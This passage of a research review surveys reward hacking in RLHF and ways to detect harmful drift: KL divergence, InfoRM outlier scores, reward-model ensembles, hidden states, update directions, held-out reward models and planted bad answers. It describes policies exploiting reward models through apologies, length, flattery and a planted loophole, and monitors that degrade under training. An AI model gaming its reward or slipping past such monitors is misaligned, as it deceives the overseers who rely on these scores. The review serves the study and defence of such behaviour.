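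The reinforcement learning formula fit these curves well, with the win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The two formulas predict different shifts in the peak when β changes, and we can't tell from these results, with only 256 posts per measurement, which formula to trust.

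The 1-billion-parameter models moved further from the reference model and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This clear effect of policy size differs from the finding by Gao and colleagues, probably because in direct alignment the policy is also its own reward model. Its implied score for an answer is proportional to log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so making the policy larger makes the scorer larger too. A distance limit that transfers between policy sizes in ordinary RLHF may not do so in DPO.

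Correcting for answer length changed the relationship between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones had almost no correlation with the win rate.

### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which model writes the answers. The usual version in RLHF, called reverse KL, averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's answers. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they plotted win rates against an estimate of forward KL. But the two versions respond very differently when a policy learns a kind of answer that the reference model almost never gives.

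Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, demonstrate this with a simulation in which each answer is a single number. The reference model draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy draws 95% of its numbers from the same distribution shifted by δ, which represents benign drift. The other 5% come from a cluster around 6, which represents a new exploit. The researchers estimated both divergences from 2,048 samples, with and without the cluster. Each z value is the increase in divergence caused by the cluster, divided by the sampling error.

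| Benign drift δ | Forward KL without → with the cluster | z | Reverse KL without → with the cluster | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.043 → 0.094 | 7.8 | 0.043 → 0.745 | 108 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 → 0.171 | 4.7 | 0.120 → 0.819 | 65 |
| 1.0 | 0.477 → 0.528 | 2.4 | 0.477 → 1.161 | 32 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 → 2.051 | 1.2 | 2.000 → 2.624 | 14 |

The cluster adds about 0.05 nats to forward KL in every row, but the sampling error grows in proportion to δ, so the signal weakens. At δ = 2, an increase of this size could easily be chance. The signal in reverse KL weakens at a similar rate but starts about 14 times stronger.

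Forward KL responds so little because the reference model's samples almost never fall in the new cluster. If a policy keeps the reference distribution for 95% of its answers, every answer is at least 95% as likely as before. Forward KL is therefore at most −log(0.95), or 0.051 nats, whatever the other 5% are. Reverse KL uses the policy's samples, 5% of which fall in the cluster, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of how improbable it was under the reference model. If a kind of answer goes from one in a million to 5% of samples, reverse KL is at least 0.49 nats. If it started at one in a billion, the minimum is 0.84 nats.

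These z values assume that the developer knows what the divergence would have been without the exploit, which nobody knows in a real run. At δ = 1, the cluster brings reverse KL to 1.16 nats, but benign drift of about 1.5 gives the same value without the cluster.

The difference between the two divergences is more informative in this simulation. A plain shift raises both equally, so it cancels out of the difference, which stays between 0.57 and 0.65 in all four rows when the cluster is present and near zero when it is absent. Li, Woo and colleagues note that a change in how varied the answers are would also make the two divergences differ, and training against a reward often makes answers less varied. Even a clear signal shows only that the policy has learned to do something new, which may be an exploit or a better way to do the task.

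They also measured both divergences in real training. Starting from the same model, they trained one trial policy to give correct answers and others on easily exploited rewards, such as one for any answer shorter than 200 tokens. In all eight comparisons, across two Qwen3 models and two kinds of task, the exploitable reward produced 2.8 to 23 times as much reverse KL per token. Forward KL was sometimes higher for the policy trained on correctness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 0.68 for that policy and 0.15 for the one rewarded for short answers.

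Comparing distances from the starting model worked only between policies with the same starting model and task. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematical correctness had a reverse KL of 1.01 nats per token, while three of the policies trained on exploitable rewards for programming tasks had values between 0.69 and 0.82. Any KL limit loose enough to allow the math policy would also have allowed these three.

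Which policy is farther from the starting model can also depend on whether distance is measured per token or per answer. The brevity policy was at 4.18 nats per token, but such policies can end up giving answers of only nine tokens, which would be about 38 nats per answer. If the correct answers averaged 300 tokens, the correctness policy would be at about 300 nats per answer. A per-answer limit would then stop the useful policy first.

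### A bound on the reward model's error

Another way to use distance is to ask how wrong the reward model's average score could be on the policy's current answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound for rewards between 0 and 1:

|average proxy reward − average true reward| ≤ C · √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of answers it was trained on. C measures how much the policy's answers differ from those. It is 1 when the two distributions match and grows as the policy moves away. C² is the average, over the reward model's training distribution, of the squared ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the training distribution. The bound follows from writing the average error on the policy's answers as a weighted average over the training answers, then applying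 the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

The bound requires that the policy never give an answer that was impossible in the training distribution, and that C and L be finite. It holds whether errors are random or depend on quality. The full theorem also accounts for the limited number of prompts and answers in the evaluation, and for the common practice of clipping extreme values in the KL penalty. With high probability, the measured objective differs from the true one by no more than the sum of the three errors. More evaluation data shrinks only the sampling error. If the developer uses the same data to choose among checkpoints, a second theorem applies, with a larger sampling error.

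In principle, the bound can show that drift is beneficial. If the reward model's training answers came from the reference model, the reference model's average score is off by at most √L and the policy's by at most C√L. So if proxy reward has risen by more than (C + 1)√L, true quality must have risen too. With a typical error √L of 0.05 and C = 2, a proxy reward gain above 0.15 would be enough.

C grows so quickly that this guarantee soon becomes useless. For best-of-n, C² is n²/(2n − 1), so C is about 10 at n = 200. With a typical error of 0.1, the bound then allows an average error of 1, which is the whole range of the reward. For any method, C is at least exp(KL/2), so with the same typical error the bound reaches 1 by a KL of 4.6 nats at the latest. Quality may still be rising well beyond that point.

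C responds to some changes that barely affect KL divergence. In the earlier example, where a policy raises the frequency of a one-in-a-million answer to one in 100, KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C is about 10. This sensitivity also makes C hard to estimate, because a few very rare answers can determine its value.

The bound also limits only the size of the error, so when C√L is large, the reward model may be overrating the policy's answers, underrating them or scoring them correctly. Calculating the bound requires L, which compares the reward model's scores with true rewards. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot observe L from human comparisons.

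## Can signals inside the models identify harmful drift?

A KL limit measures only how much the probabilities of answers have changed, so it can block a harmless change of spelling and allow a rise in invented facts. The reward model and the policy calculate much more than that about each answer. Researchers have searched these internal calculations for signs of harmful drift, such as answers that the reward model represents unusually or training updates that change direction.

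### How the InfoRM detector works

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that also serves as a detector of harmful drift. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into thousands of numbers and combines them into a score. InfoRM first compresses these numbers into a "latent" vector of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network calculates the score from this vector alone.

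The squeeze is an information bottleneck, which makes the model pay for every detail it keeps about an answer. For each latent number, the model outputs a mean m and a spread s, then draws the number at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. Training adds a charge to the usual preference loss for each answer in a pair:

charge = 0.1 × Σ ½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The sum runs over the latent numbers, and 0.1 is the coefficient that worked best. A number with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the loss. A number with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 carries some information about the answer and adds 0.08. Training favors keeping a detail only if it improves the prediction of people's choices by more than it adds to the loss.

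A bias in annotators' choices can survive the bottleneck. For example, if annotators tended to pick longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck can retain it. It does seem to weaken this bias, however, since Llama2-7B policies trained against InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model.

The detector compares the policy's answers with the reference model's in four steps:

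1. InfoRM converts a set of the reference model's answers into latent vectors. Their average μ and covariance matrix Σ describe where those answers lie and how widely they spread in each direction.
2. InfoRM converts each of the policy's answers into a vector z, and the developer calculates its squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
3. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, their D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are latent numbers. The p-value is the chance that such a variable exceeds the answer's D².
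4. The detector flags an answer as an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01. The share of answers it flags is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference model's answers hardly vary. Suppose there were only two latent numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the average by 0.5 on the first number alone has a D² of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.88, while the same difference on the second number alone gives a D² of 25 and a p-value of about four in a million. When Miao and colleagues tried straight-line distance instead on Llama2-7B, the hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily.

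With 128 latent numbers, a reference answer's D² averages 128, and in theory 1% of the reference model's own answers exceed the cut-off of about 168. However, Miao and colleagues first apply a further mapping that makes hacked answers stand out more, and a filter that keeps only vectors near the centre so that the data look closer to normal. Removing the extremes shrinks the estimated spread, so the detector may flag more than 1% of ordinary reference answers. A developer could measure the actual rate by running the detector on a fresh batch of reference answers.

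### From unusual to harmful

The p-value measures how unusual an answer would be for the reference model. A p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance that the answer is hacked. The answer may be unusual because it is much better than anything the reference model writes.

Squaring the distance also discards the direction of the shift. Suppose training shifts the average of each of the 128 latent numbers by half a standard deviation and leaves their spread unchanged. About a third of the policy's answers become outliers, and the share would be the same if every number had shifted the opposite way.

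Other changes barely affect the share of outliers. InfoRM calculates the score from the latent vector, so the score can't rise unless the vectors move. But if the score were a simple weighted sum of the latent numbers, training could raise it by three standard deviations along a single direction while increasing the share of outliers only from 1% to about 4%. Random variation in the other 127 directions would hide most of the shift, whether it came from better answers or from an exploit.

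The link between outliers and harm therefore depends on GPT-4's labels. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt and an answer and asked whether the answer showed reward hacking. They told it to say yes if the answer severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. These faults are common results of reward hacking, but the list leaves out others, such as flattery and confident false statements. The labels also don't show that the reward model caused the faults.

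Miao and colleagues tested four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on 15 datasets. In all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from the reference model's answers, while the policy's other answers stayed close to them. The policies were trained on prompts from two of the datasets, and the other 13 were used only for testing, so the 60 combinations are not 60 separate training runs. The evidence comes from four base models, apparently with one run for each training method.

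When the policy was trained against a standard reward model, its MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply, and its win rate fell late in training. Policies trained against InfoRM kept a low MOP and a steady win rate on helpfulness prompts. On harmlessness prompts, their win rate fell somewhat late in training, and their answers moved slightly away from the reference model's.

The plots show a clear separation, but Miao and colleagues don't calculate recall or a false alarm rate from it. Those rates would matter most for a policy that has learned to write new kinds of good answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hacked, and the detector flags 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 900 normal answers, 91% of its flags are correct. But if the policy has learned a new and better style, and the detector flags 20% of the normal answers, only 33% of its flags are correct.

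We can't tell from this study's healthy runs how often that happens, because they had stayed close to the reference model in the latent space. Some stayed close because of the training method, in which Miao and colleagues subtracted from each answer's reward a penalty proportional to the answer's Mahalanobis distance. A low MOP in those runs shows that the penalty worked, but not whether the detector would have accepted a good policy that had moved further.

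MOP was still useful in practice. On Llama2-7B, it stayed low when the bottleneck coefficient was at least 0.1, and 0.1 also gave the best win rate as judged by GPT-4. Using MOP to decide when to stop training against a standard reward model gave a higher win rate than training to the end or adding a KL penalty, though stopping at a fixed early step might have done as well.

The method needs InfoRM's latent space. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's internal representations did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A developer can still train a policy against a standard reward model and use InfoRM as a monitor, as the researchers did for many of their measurements.

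### How reward models handle unfamiliar answers

Unusual answers would be a reasonable cause for concern if reward models were less accurate on them. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Accuracy fell when either the prompts or the answers differed from the training data, and it fell more for unfamiliar answers than for unfamiliar prompts. Calibration also worsened. For example, when a well-calibrated reward model predicts an 80% chance that people will prefer an answer, they prefer it 80% of the time. LeVine and colleagues also adapted a method from image and text classification to detect unfamiliar prompts and answers.

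This matters for reinforcement learning because training changes the answers far more than the prompts. In the earlier experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, accuracy fell as the policy changed, which fits the same pattern.

Later results suggest accuracy on unfamiliar material varies widely. The table gives the share of comparisons that reward models ranked correctly in tests by Miao and colleagues. Each cell lists the score for a standard reward model first and for InfoRM second. Anthropic-Helpful resembles the training data, while RewardBench and HelpSteer are unfamiliar.

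| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | RewardBench | HelpSteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 73.6% → 73.7% | 64.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 60.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 73.4% → 73.6% | 68.9% → 71.2% | 59.8% → 62.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7% → 73.6% | 70.0% → 72.1% | 60.3% → 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7% → 74.4% | 77.3% → 78.5% | 59.7% → 62.3% |

The standard reward models scored about 13 to 16 percentage points lower on HelpSteer than on familiar data. On RewardBench, the Llama2 model scored nearly nine points lower, but the Qwen model scored higher. The benchmarks differ in both difficulty and familiarity, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The table does show that a reward model can rank unfamiliar answers well, and that the bottleneck helps slightly more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

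An alarm for unfamiliar answers therefore warns only that the reward model's score may be less reliable than usual.

### Disagreement among reward models

Another way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Two reward models can fit the same recorded human choices equally well but score a new kind of answer differently. Wide disagreement on an answer suggests that the training data did not determine its score.

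Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. The third method gives each answer the reward

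R = average of the scores − λ · variance of the scores

Averaging the reward models' scores didn't always prevent overoptimisation, because one model that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the average. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to make the test more realistic. Best-of-n then overoptimised against the average score, but not against the lowest score or the penalised score, even with 12,500 samples per prompt.

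Optimising either the lowest score or the penalised score with PPO reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The main PPO comparison used three runs per method.

This is good evidence that disagreement contained useful information about errors in the scores. But Coste and colleagues used disagreement to change the reward, and a penalty can help training even if it often applies to good answers. An alarm would also need a threshold for disagreement.

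Disagreement fails as a warning when the reward models share an error. Write the score from reward model i as

rᵢ = q + c + eᵢ

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the reward models share, and eᵢ is an error of its own. The variance across reward models depends only on the eᵢ, because q and c are the same for all of them. Adding more reward models averages out the individual errors but leaves c untouched. In the table, the penalty uses λ = 0.5.

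| | Five scores | Variance | Reward after penalty | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reward model is wrong | 3.5, 0.5, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| All five share an error | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.004 | 2.00 | 0 |

In the second row, the answer is worse but its reward is higher, and the problem is not visible in the scores. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share errors, since they can all pick up the annotators' biases.

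Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar performance on familiar data could give very different rewards to an optimised policy's answers, which makes their disagreement informative. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when only the fine-tuning differed. Yet several kinds of reward hacking survived in both kinds of ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

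More recent comparisons also show that ensembles give partial protection. Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B policies with several methods and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of an InfoRM policy. On harmlessness prompts, the InfoRM policy beat the one trained on a single standard reward model 64% of the time and lost 8%. Against three kinds of ensemble, it won 49–54% and lost 12–16%. Against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, it won 35% and lost 28%. The ensembles therefore did better than a single reward model without a penalty but worse than one with a KL penalty. On helpfulness prompts, the ensembles did better than the KL penalty.

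Disagreement can also be meaningless, because two reward models can rank every answer identically and still give scores that differ by a constant. A developer needs to remove this constant before measuring disagreement, for example by subtracting each model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt.

### What the policy's hidden states contain

As the policy language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, looked for signs of reward hacking in these hidden states.

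The researchers illustrate the problem with one case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept producing apologies until training collapsed. The other evidence comes from 100 prompts and one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the researchers manually sorted answers generated during training into eight hacked and eight normal ones. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each answer and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of these averages, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

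| Pair of answers | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| Both hacked | 0.67 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

The two groups clearly differ, but some separation was likely because hidden states reflect what a text says, and an answer full of apologies says something different from a normal one. The similarities also can't show which group is harmful. Huang and colleagues knew because they had read the answers. In a new run, the two groups might be old answers and better ones.

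The policy's hidden states also change during training when the answer stays the same. When the researchers ran the same answers through the policy at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240, they found significantly different hidden states at each step. They checked only four answers to one prompt, but the effect is a problem for any detector that compares current hidden states with a stored set from the start of training, because part of the difference would come from changes in the policy's parameters rather than in the text of the answers. InfoRM avoids this problem because its parameters stay fixed, so the same answer always produces the same distribution of latent vectors.

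Huang and colleagues used hidden states to improve the reward model rather than to flag harmful drift. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model's scoring layer and updates a small part of the reward model after each round. With one reinforcement learning algorithm and Llama3-8B, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a public chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance lowered the win rate to 26.4%. The hidden states therefore contain information that a reward model can be trained to use.

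R2M updates the reward model without new human judgements. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. If the reward model already overrates apologies, an apology may be labelled as preferred and strengthen the error. Such errors apparently did not dominate in the experiments, since accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% and 78.6% after training with two different policies.

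### When training changes direction

A detector can also be based on how training changes the policy's parameters, rather than on the policy's answers. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that healthy training keeps moving the parameters in roughly the same direction, and that this direction changes when the policy starts to exploit a loophole.

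For each weight matrix W, a grid of parameters in the policy, they computed the total change since the start of training, W_t − W_0. Singular value decomposition splits this change into simpler parts, ordered by size. The largest part has an output direction, which describes the main way the change affects the layer's output. They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80, again using cosine similarity.

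In a clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run with reward hacking, it was roughly 0.2 lower, at about 0.6 (53 degrees), and in some individual layers it fell below 0.1. The pattern was the same with the five largest parts instead of one.

These figures appear to rest on one run of each kind. The task was also unusual for RLHF: Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a planted loophole and no learned reward model. Under ordinary training, the model soon learned to exploit the loophole, and proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The comparison between steps 20 and 80 therefore spans a sudden switch from solving problems to exploiting the loophole. A policy that gradually becomes wordier might not produce such a visible change.

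The measure also depends on how far the policy moves after the first checkpoint. The change at step 80 includes the change already made by step 20, which guarantees some similarity unless later training undoes it. Treat the two stages as arrows, with the first of length a and the second of length b at right angles to it. The similarity between the first arrow and the total is then

a / √(a² + b²)

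The similarity is 0.8 if the second arrow is 0.75 times as long as the first, and 0.6 if it is 1.33 times as long. Two runs can therefore turn by the same angle after step 20 and still have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, because one moved further. A healthy policy that learned a second skill after step 20 could look like the hacking run.

Deng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the direction of policy updates matters. They first trained briefly on clean examples to find a set of trusted directions, then let reinforcement learning update the policy only along those. Under ordinary training, true reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. With five trusted directions, it peaked at 0.530 and was still 0.529 after two passes. True reward rose as high as under ordinary training and then stayed there, so the restriction did more than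 slow training down.

So in this task, the policy could learn the mathematics within the trusted directions while largely avoiding the loophole. Finding those directions required examples of healthy learning, which are easier to get for mathematics with known answers than for open-ended advice.

### Did healthy runs move just as far?

Each of these signals could be detecting change rather than harm. The most direct test is to compare a harmful run with a healthy run that has moved the same distance from the reference model. If the signal still differs between the two runs, distance alone can't explain the difference.

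| Signal | Evidence | Comparison with equally distant healthy runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outliers in InfoRM | Four base models, tested on 15 datasets | None reported; the healthy runs stayed closer to the reference model in the latent space |
| Disagreement among reward models | Three PPO runs per method in the main comparison | Gold reward was plotted against KL divergence, but disagreement served as a penalty, not an alarm |
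| Hidden-state similarity | One model and 100 prompts | None; the test compared answers, not runs |
| Update direction | Apparently one clean run and one hacking run | None reported |

In the R2M experiments, policies moved further from the reference model in KL divergence than those trained in the ordinary way, and they also scored better on the benchmarks. These runs are suitable for checking the similarity test, but Huang and colleagues did not apply it to them. If the hidden states of the better policies also became dissimilar to those of normal answers, the test would be measuring distance from the reference model rather than harm.

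*InfoRM*, the 2024 forerunner of the later InfoRM paper, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, provides another useful pair of policies to compare. Both had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. As KL divergence grew, gold reward fell for the policy trained against a standard reward model and kept rising for the one trained against InfoRM. Comparing the two policies' outlier shares at equal KL divergence would test whether the detector can distinguish a harmful run from a healthy one that has also drifted, using gold reward to identify which is which.

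A signal that passes such a test could still become unreliable once it influences training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a detector used in training can lose accuracy as the policy's internal representations change.

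## Which checks outside the reward model show the direction of drift?

A developer can keep a check out of the training loop so that the policy is never trained to satisfy it. But the check can show whether quality is rising or falling only if its errors differ from the training reward's. If both overrate the same kind of answer, a policy that learns to write such answers will raise both scores.

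The most common checks are a second reward model, deliberate changes to answers, planted bad answers, tests of particular skills, and fresh human judgements. Each shares fewer errors with the training reward than the one before it, though even human judges can share some.

### A second reward model

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons into two halves and fitted a "train" reward model to one and a "test" reward model to the other. They trained policies against the train model and used the test model only to score the results. Their models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

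In every case the two scores agreed closely early in training, but later the test model gave the lower score. Bai and colleagues concluded that the reward models became gradually less reliable at higher scores, so the experiment doesn't identify a single score at which developers should stop training. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The 52-billion-parameter test model eventually gave low scores to policies trained against small reward models.

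The scores can diverge very early. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated the test with best-of-n, choosing answers with one reward model and scoring them with another trained on separate data. On HH-RLHF, a public set of assistant conversations, the two scores diverged only slightly, and only at higher values of n. On SHP, a set of Reddit replies, they diverged at about four answers per prompt, a KL divergence of only 0.64 nats.

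As with an ensemble, errors that both reward models share don't show up as disagreement. The gap between the two scores roughly measures how far the policy has exploited flaws that only the train model has. The table shows two invented runs.

| | Gain in train score | Gain in test score | Gap | Gain in true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly real improvement | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
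| Mostly shared error | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The harmful run has the smaller gap. A large gap also doesn't establish harm, because the test score can lag behind the train score while quality is still improving. A falling test score is better evidence of harm than a gap. It means either quality has dropped or a shared error has shrunk, and training against the train model doesn't reward the policy for shrinking a shared error.

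Bai and colleagues trained their train and test models on two halves of one dataset, and they warn that both may fail in the same way. Their harmlessness data provides a likely example. To collect it, they asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and then pick the more harmful of two answers. The comparisons therefore contained many answers to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. A random split would have left the same gap in both halves, so a test model would probably have scored these replies highly too.

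The preference models also tended to favor plausible falsehoods. In one test, they strongly preferred a subtly inaccurate explanation of how the US president is elected, falsely presented as the result of a Google search, to an honest "I don't know." Bai and colleagues suspect this was partly because a person had written the inaccurate answer, while the models had been trained only on machine-written ones.

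A second reward model is more independent if its training data comes from different labellers and different prompts. It also has to be accurate on the policy's answers, which a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee.

Keeping a check out of training doesn't fully protect it. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against a language model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate, and vice versa. A second reward model is less exposed to this problem than a probe because it reads only the policy's answers, not its internal state.

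### Changing the form of an answer

Developers can also test what the original reward model responds to by changing something in an answer that shouldn't affect its quality, such as the formatting, and scoring the answer again.

Bai and colleagues used a simple version to look for gender bias. They put 76 occupations and 12 pairs of gendered words into short sentences such as "The CEO was a lady", then compared the scores. Any change of wording moves a score a little, which could be mistaken for bias, so they also measured the effect of swapping two words of the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend". Those swaps moved the scores at least as much as changing the gender did, so the researchers found no substantial bias.

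The same method can show the direction of drift. In the earlier example of two runs with identical score histograms, run A gained 1 point of quality, while run B gained 2 points of style and lost 1 of quality. If the developer rewrites the answers from both runs in the original style and scores them again, run A still scores 1 point above its starting level, but run B scores 1 point below. The rewriting has to remove all the added style without changing the content, which is hard when the two are mixed. For example, cutting a long answer may remove padding or a useful caveat.

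Evaluator Stress Tests turn this idea into a detector. The method makes controlled changes to an answer's form, checks that the meaning has survived, and looks for score gains that depend on the form. Its reported precision (the share of alarms that are correct) for reinforcement learning agents is 78.4%, and its reported recall is 81.7%. These figures are poor evidence for the method because the same researchers had already reported them in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) for a set of six detectors, none of which changes an answer and scores it again.

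The earlier experiment covered 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid mazes. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3% contained reward hacking. Together with the precision and recall, that share implies a false alarm rate of about 6%. The detectors missed 18.3% of the hacking episodes.

Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward. One detects a change in their ratio, and the other detects a drop in their correlation. Removing either one lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any of the other four left it at 0.79 or higher. The set therefore relied most on the true reward, which the developer of a language model usually can't observe. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs a well-defined true objective.

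Even a well-designed stress test shares most of the training reward's errors, because the same reward model does the scoring. The test can reveal only the effects of features that the developer thinks to vary. For example, if a policy has learned to invent supporting evidence, changing the formatting won't remove that evidence, and the reward model will still reward it.

### Planting answers known to be bad

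The developer can also give the reward function answers that are known to be bad and see how it scores them. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for companies that train models for customers. The customer supplies the reward function, which may reward harmful answers by accident or by design, and the company sees only the scores it returns.

For a given prompt, the company would normally send 24 of the policy's answers to be scored. Bait replaces six of them, at random, with harmful answers from a separate model, without revealing which ones. The company then calculates

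δ = average reward of the planted answers − average reward of the policy's answers

If δ is zero or above, Bait treats the reward function as harmful for that prompt and reverses the sign of the rewards before the policy learns from them. Unlike most thresholds in drift monitoring, zero has a clear meaning, because an answer that scores above the policy's average tends to become more common. A positive δ therefore means that training would push the policy towards the planted answers if it ever wrote them.

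In simulated training on three ordinary tasks mixed with harmful prompts, Bait lowered the average harmfulness score from 49.7 to 14.5. Average accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 68.0% without Bait and 68.6% with it, so the test can't often have reversed the rewards for useful work. On two of the tasks, the harmfulness score varied widely between repeated runs.

Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the test misses a harmful reward function. If rewards run from 0 to C, the expected value of δ is β, and ε of the G answers are planted, the chance of a miss is at most

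2 · exp(−min(ε, G − ε) · β² / (2C²))

In their example, planted answers mostly scored 6 to 10 and the policy's answers 0 to 2. With C = 10 and a typical difference of 7, the limit is 46% for a single prompt. With the largest possible difference, it is still 10%. The actual rate is probably much lower because the formula allows for the worst possible spread of scores. Planting 12 answers instead of 6 would lower the limit from 46% to 11%.

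Bait checks a reward function supplied by someone else, and it would need some changes to monitor drift against a learned reward model. It compares a planted answer's score with the policy's current average, which rises during training. Suppose a planted answer full of empty flattery scores 1.0 and the policy's average starts at 0. The test is correctly positive. If the policy then learns to flatter and its average reaches 1.5, the test becomes negative, although the reward model is just as wrong as before and the policy is worse.

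A developer can avoid this by comparing the planted answers with a fixed set of good answers to the same prompts. A frozen reward model always gives the same result on these answers, so one test before training is enough. More tests are useful when the policy starts to write something new. If someone reading its answers finds a suspicious habit, the developer can write bad answers with that habit and see whether the reward model prefers them to good answers without it.

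The labels on planted answers come from outside the reward model and don't share its errors. But the choice of which answers to plant may reflect the same errors indirectly, since a developer who didn't think of flattery when writing the labelling instructions may not think to plant flattering answers. A reward model can also reject every obviously harmful answer and still overrate a subtle exploit.

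### Tests of particular skills

Downstream tests measure how well the policy performs specific tasks, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that run. Scoring against an answer key avoids the labellers' bias towards long or confident answers, so these tests share fewer errors with a reward model than another reward model would. However, they can miss changes outside the tested tasks. For example, a policy can improve at mathematics while becoming more evasive in conversation.

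A rising test score can also overstate how much a skill has improved. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same test score as training on the test questions themselves. The trained models still struggled with unfamiliar kinds of question, changes in difficulty and counterfactual versions of problems. If the score on such a benchmark rises as the policy drifts, the policy may only have adapted to the benchmark's style of question.

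Tests that use a language model as the judge share many of a reward model's errors. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, gives an example from 2024, when developers reported that their 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a language model. The advantage didn't carry over to real use. Longer answers had raised models' scores on the benchmark so much that its maintainers added a correction for length. If a reward model had the same preference for length, its scores would have agreed with the judge's throughout. The biases can also be hard to separate, since Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe hacking of language model judges as often subtle and involving several biases at once.

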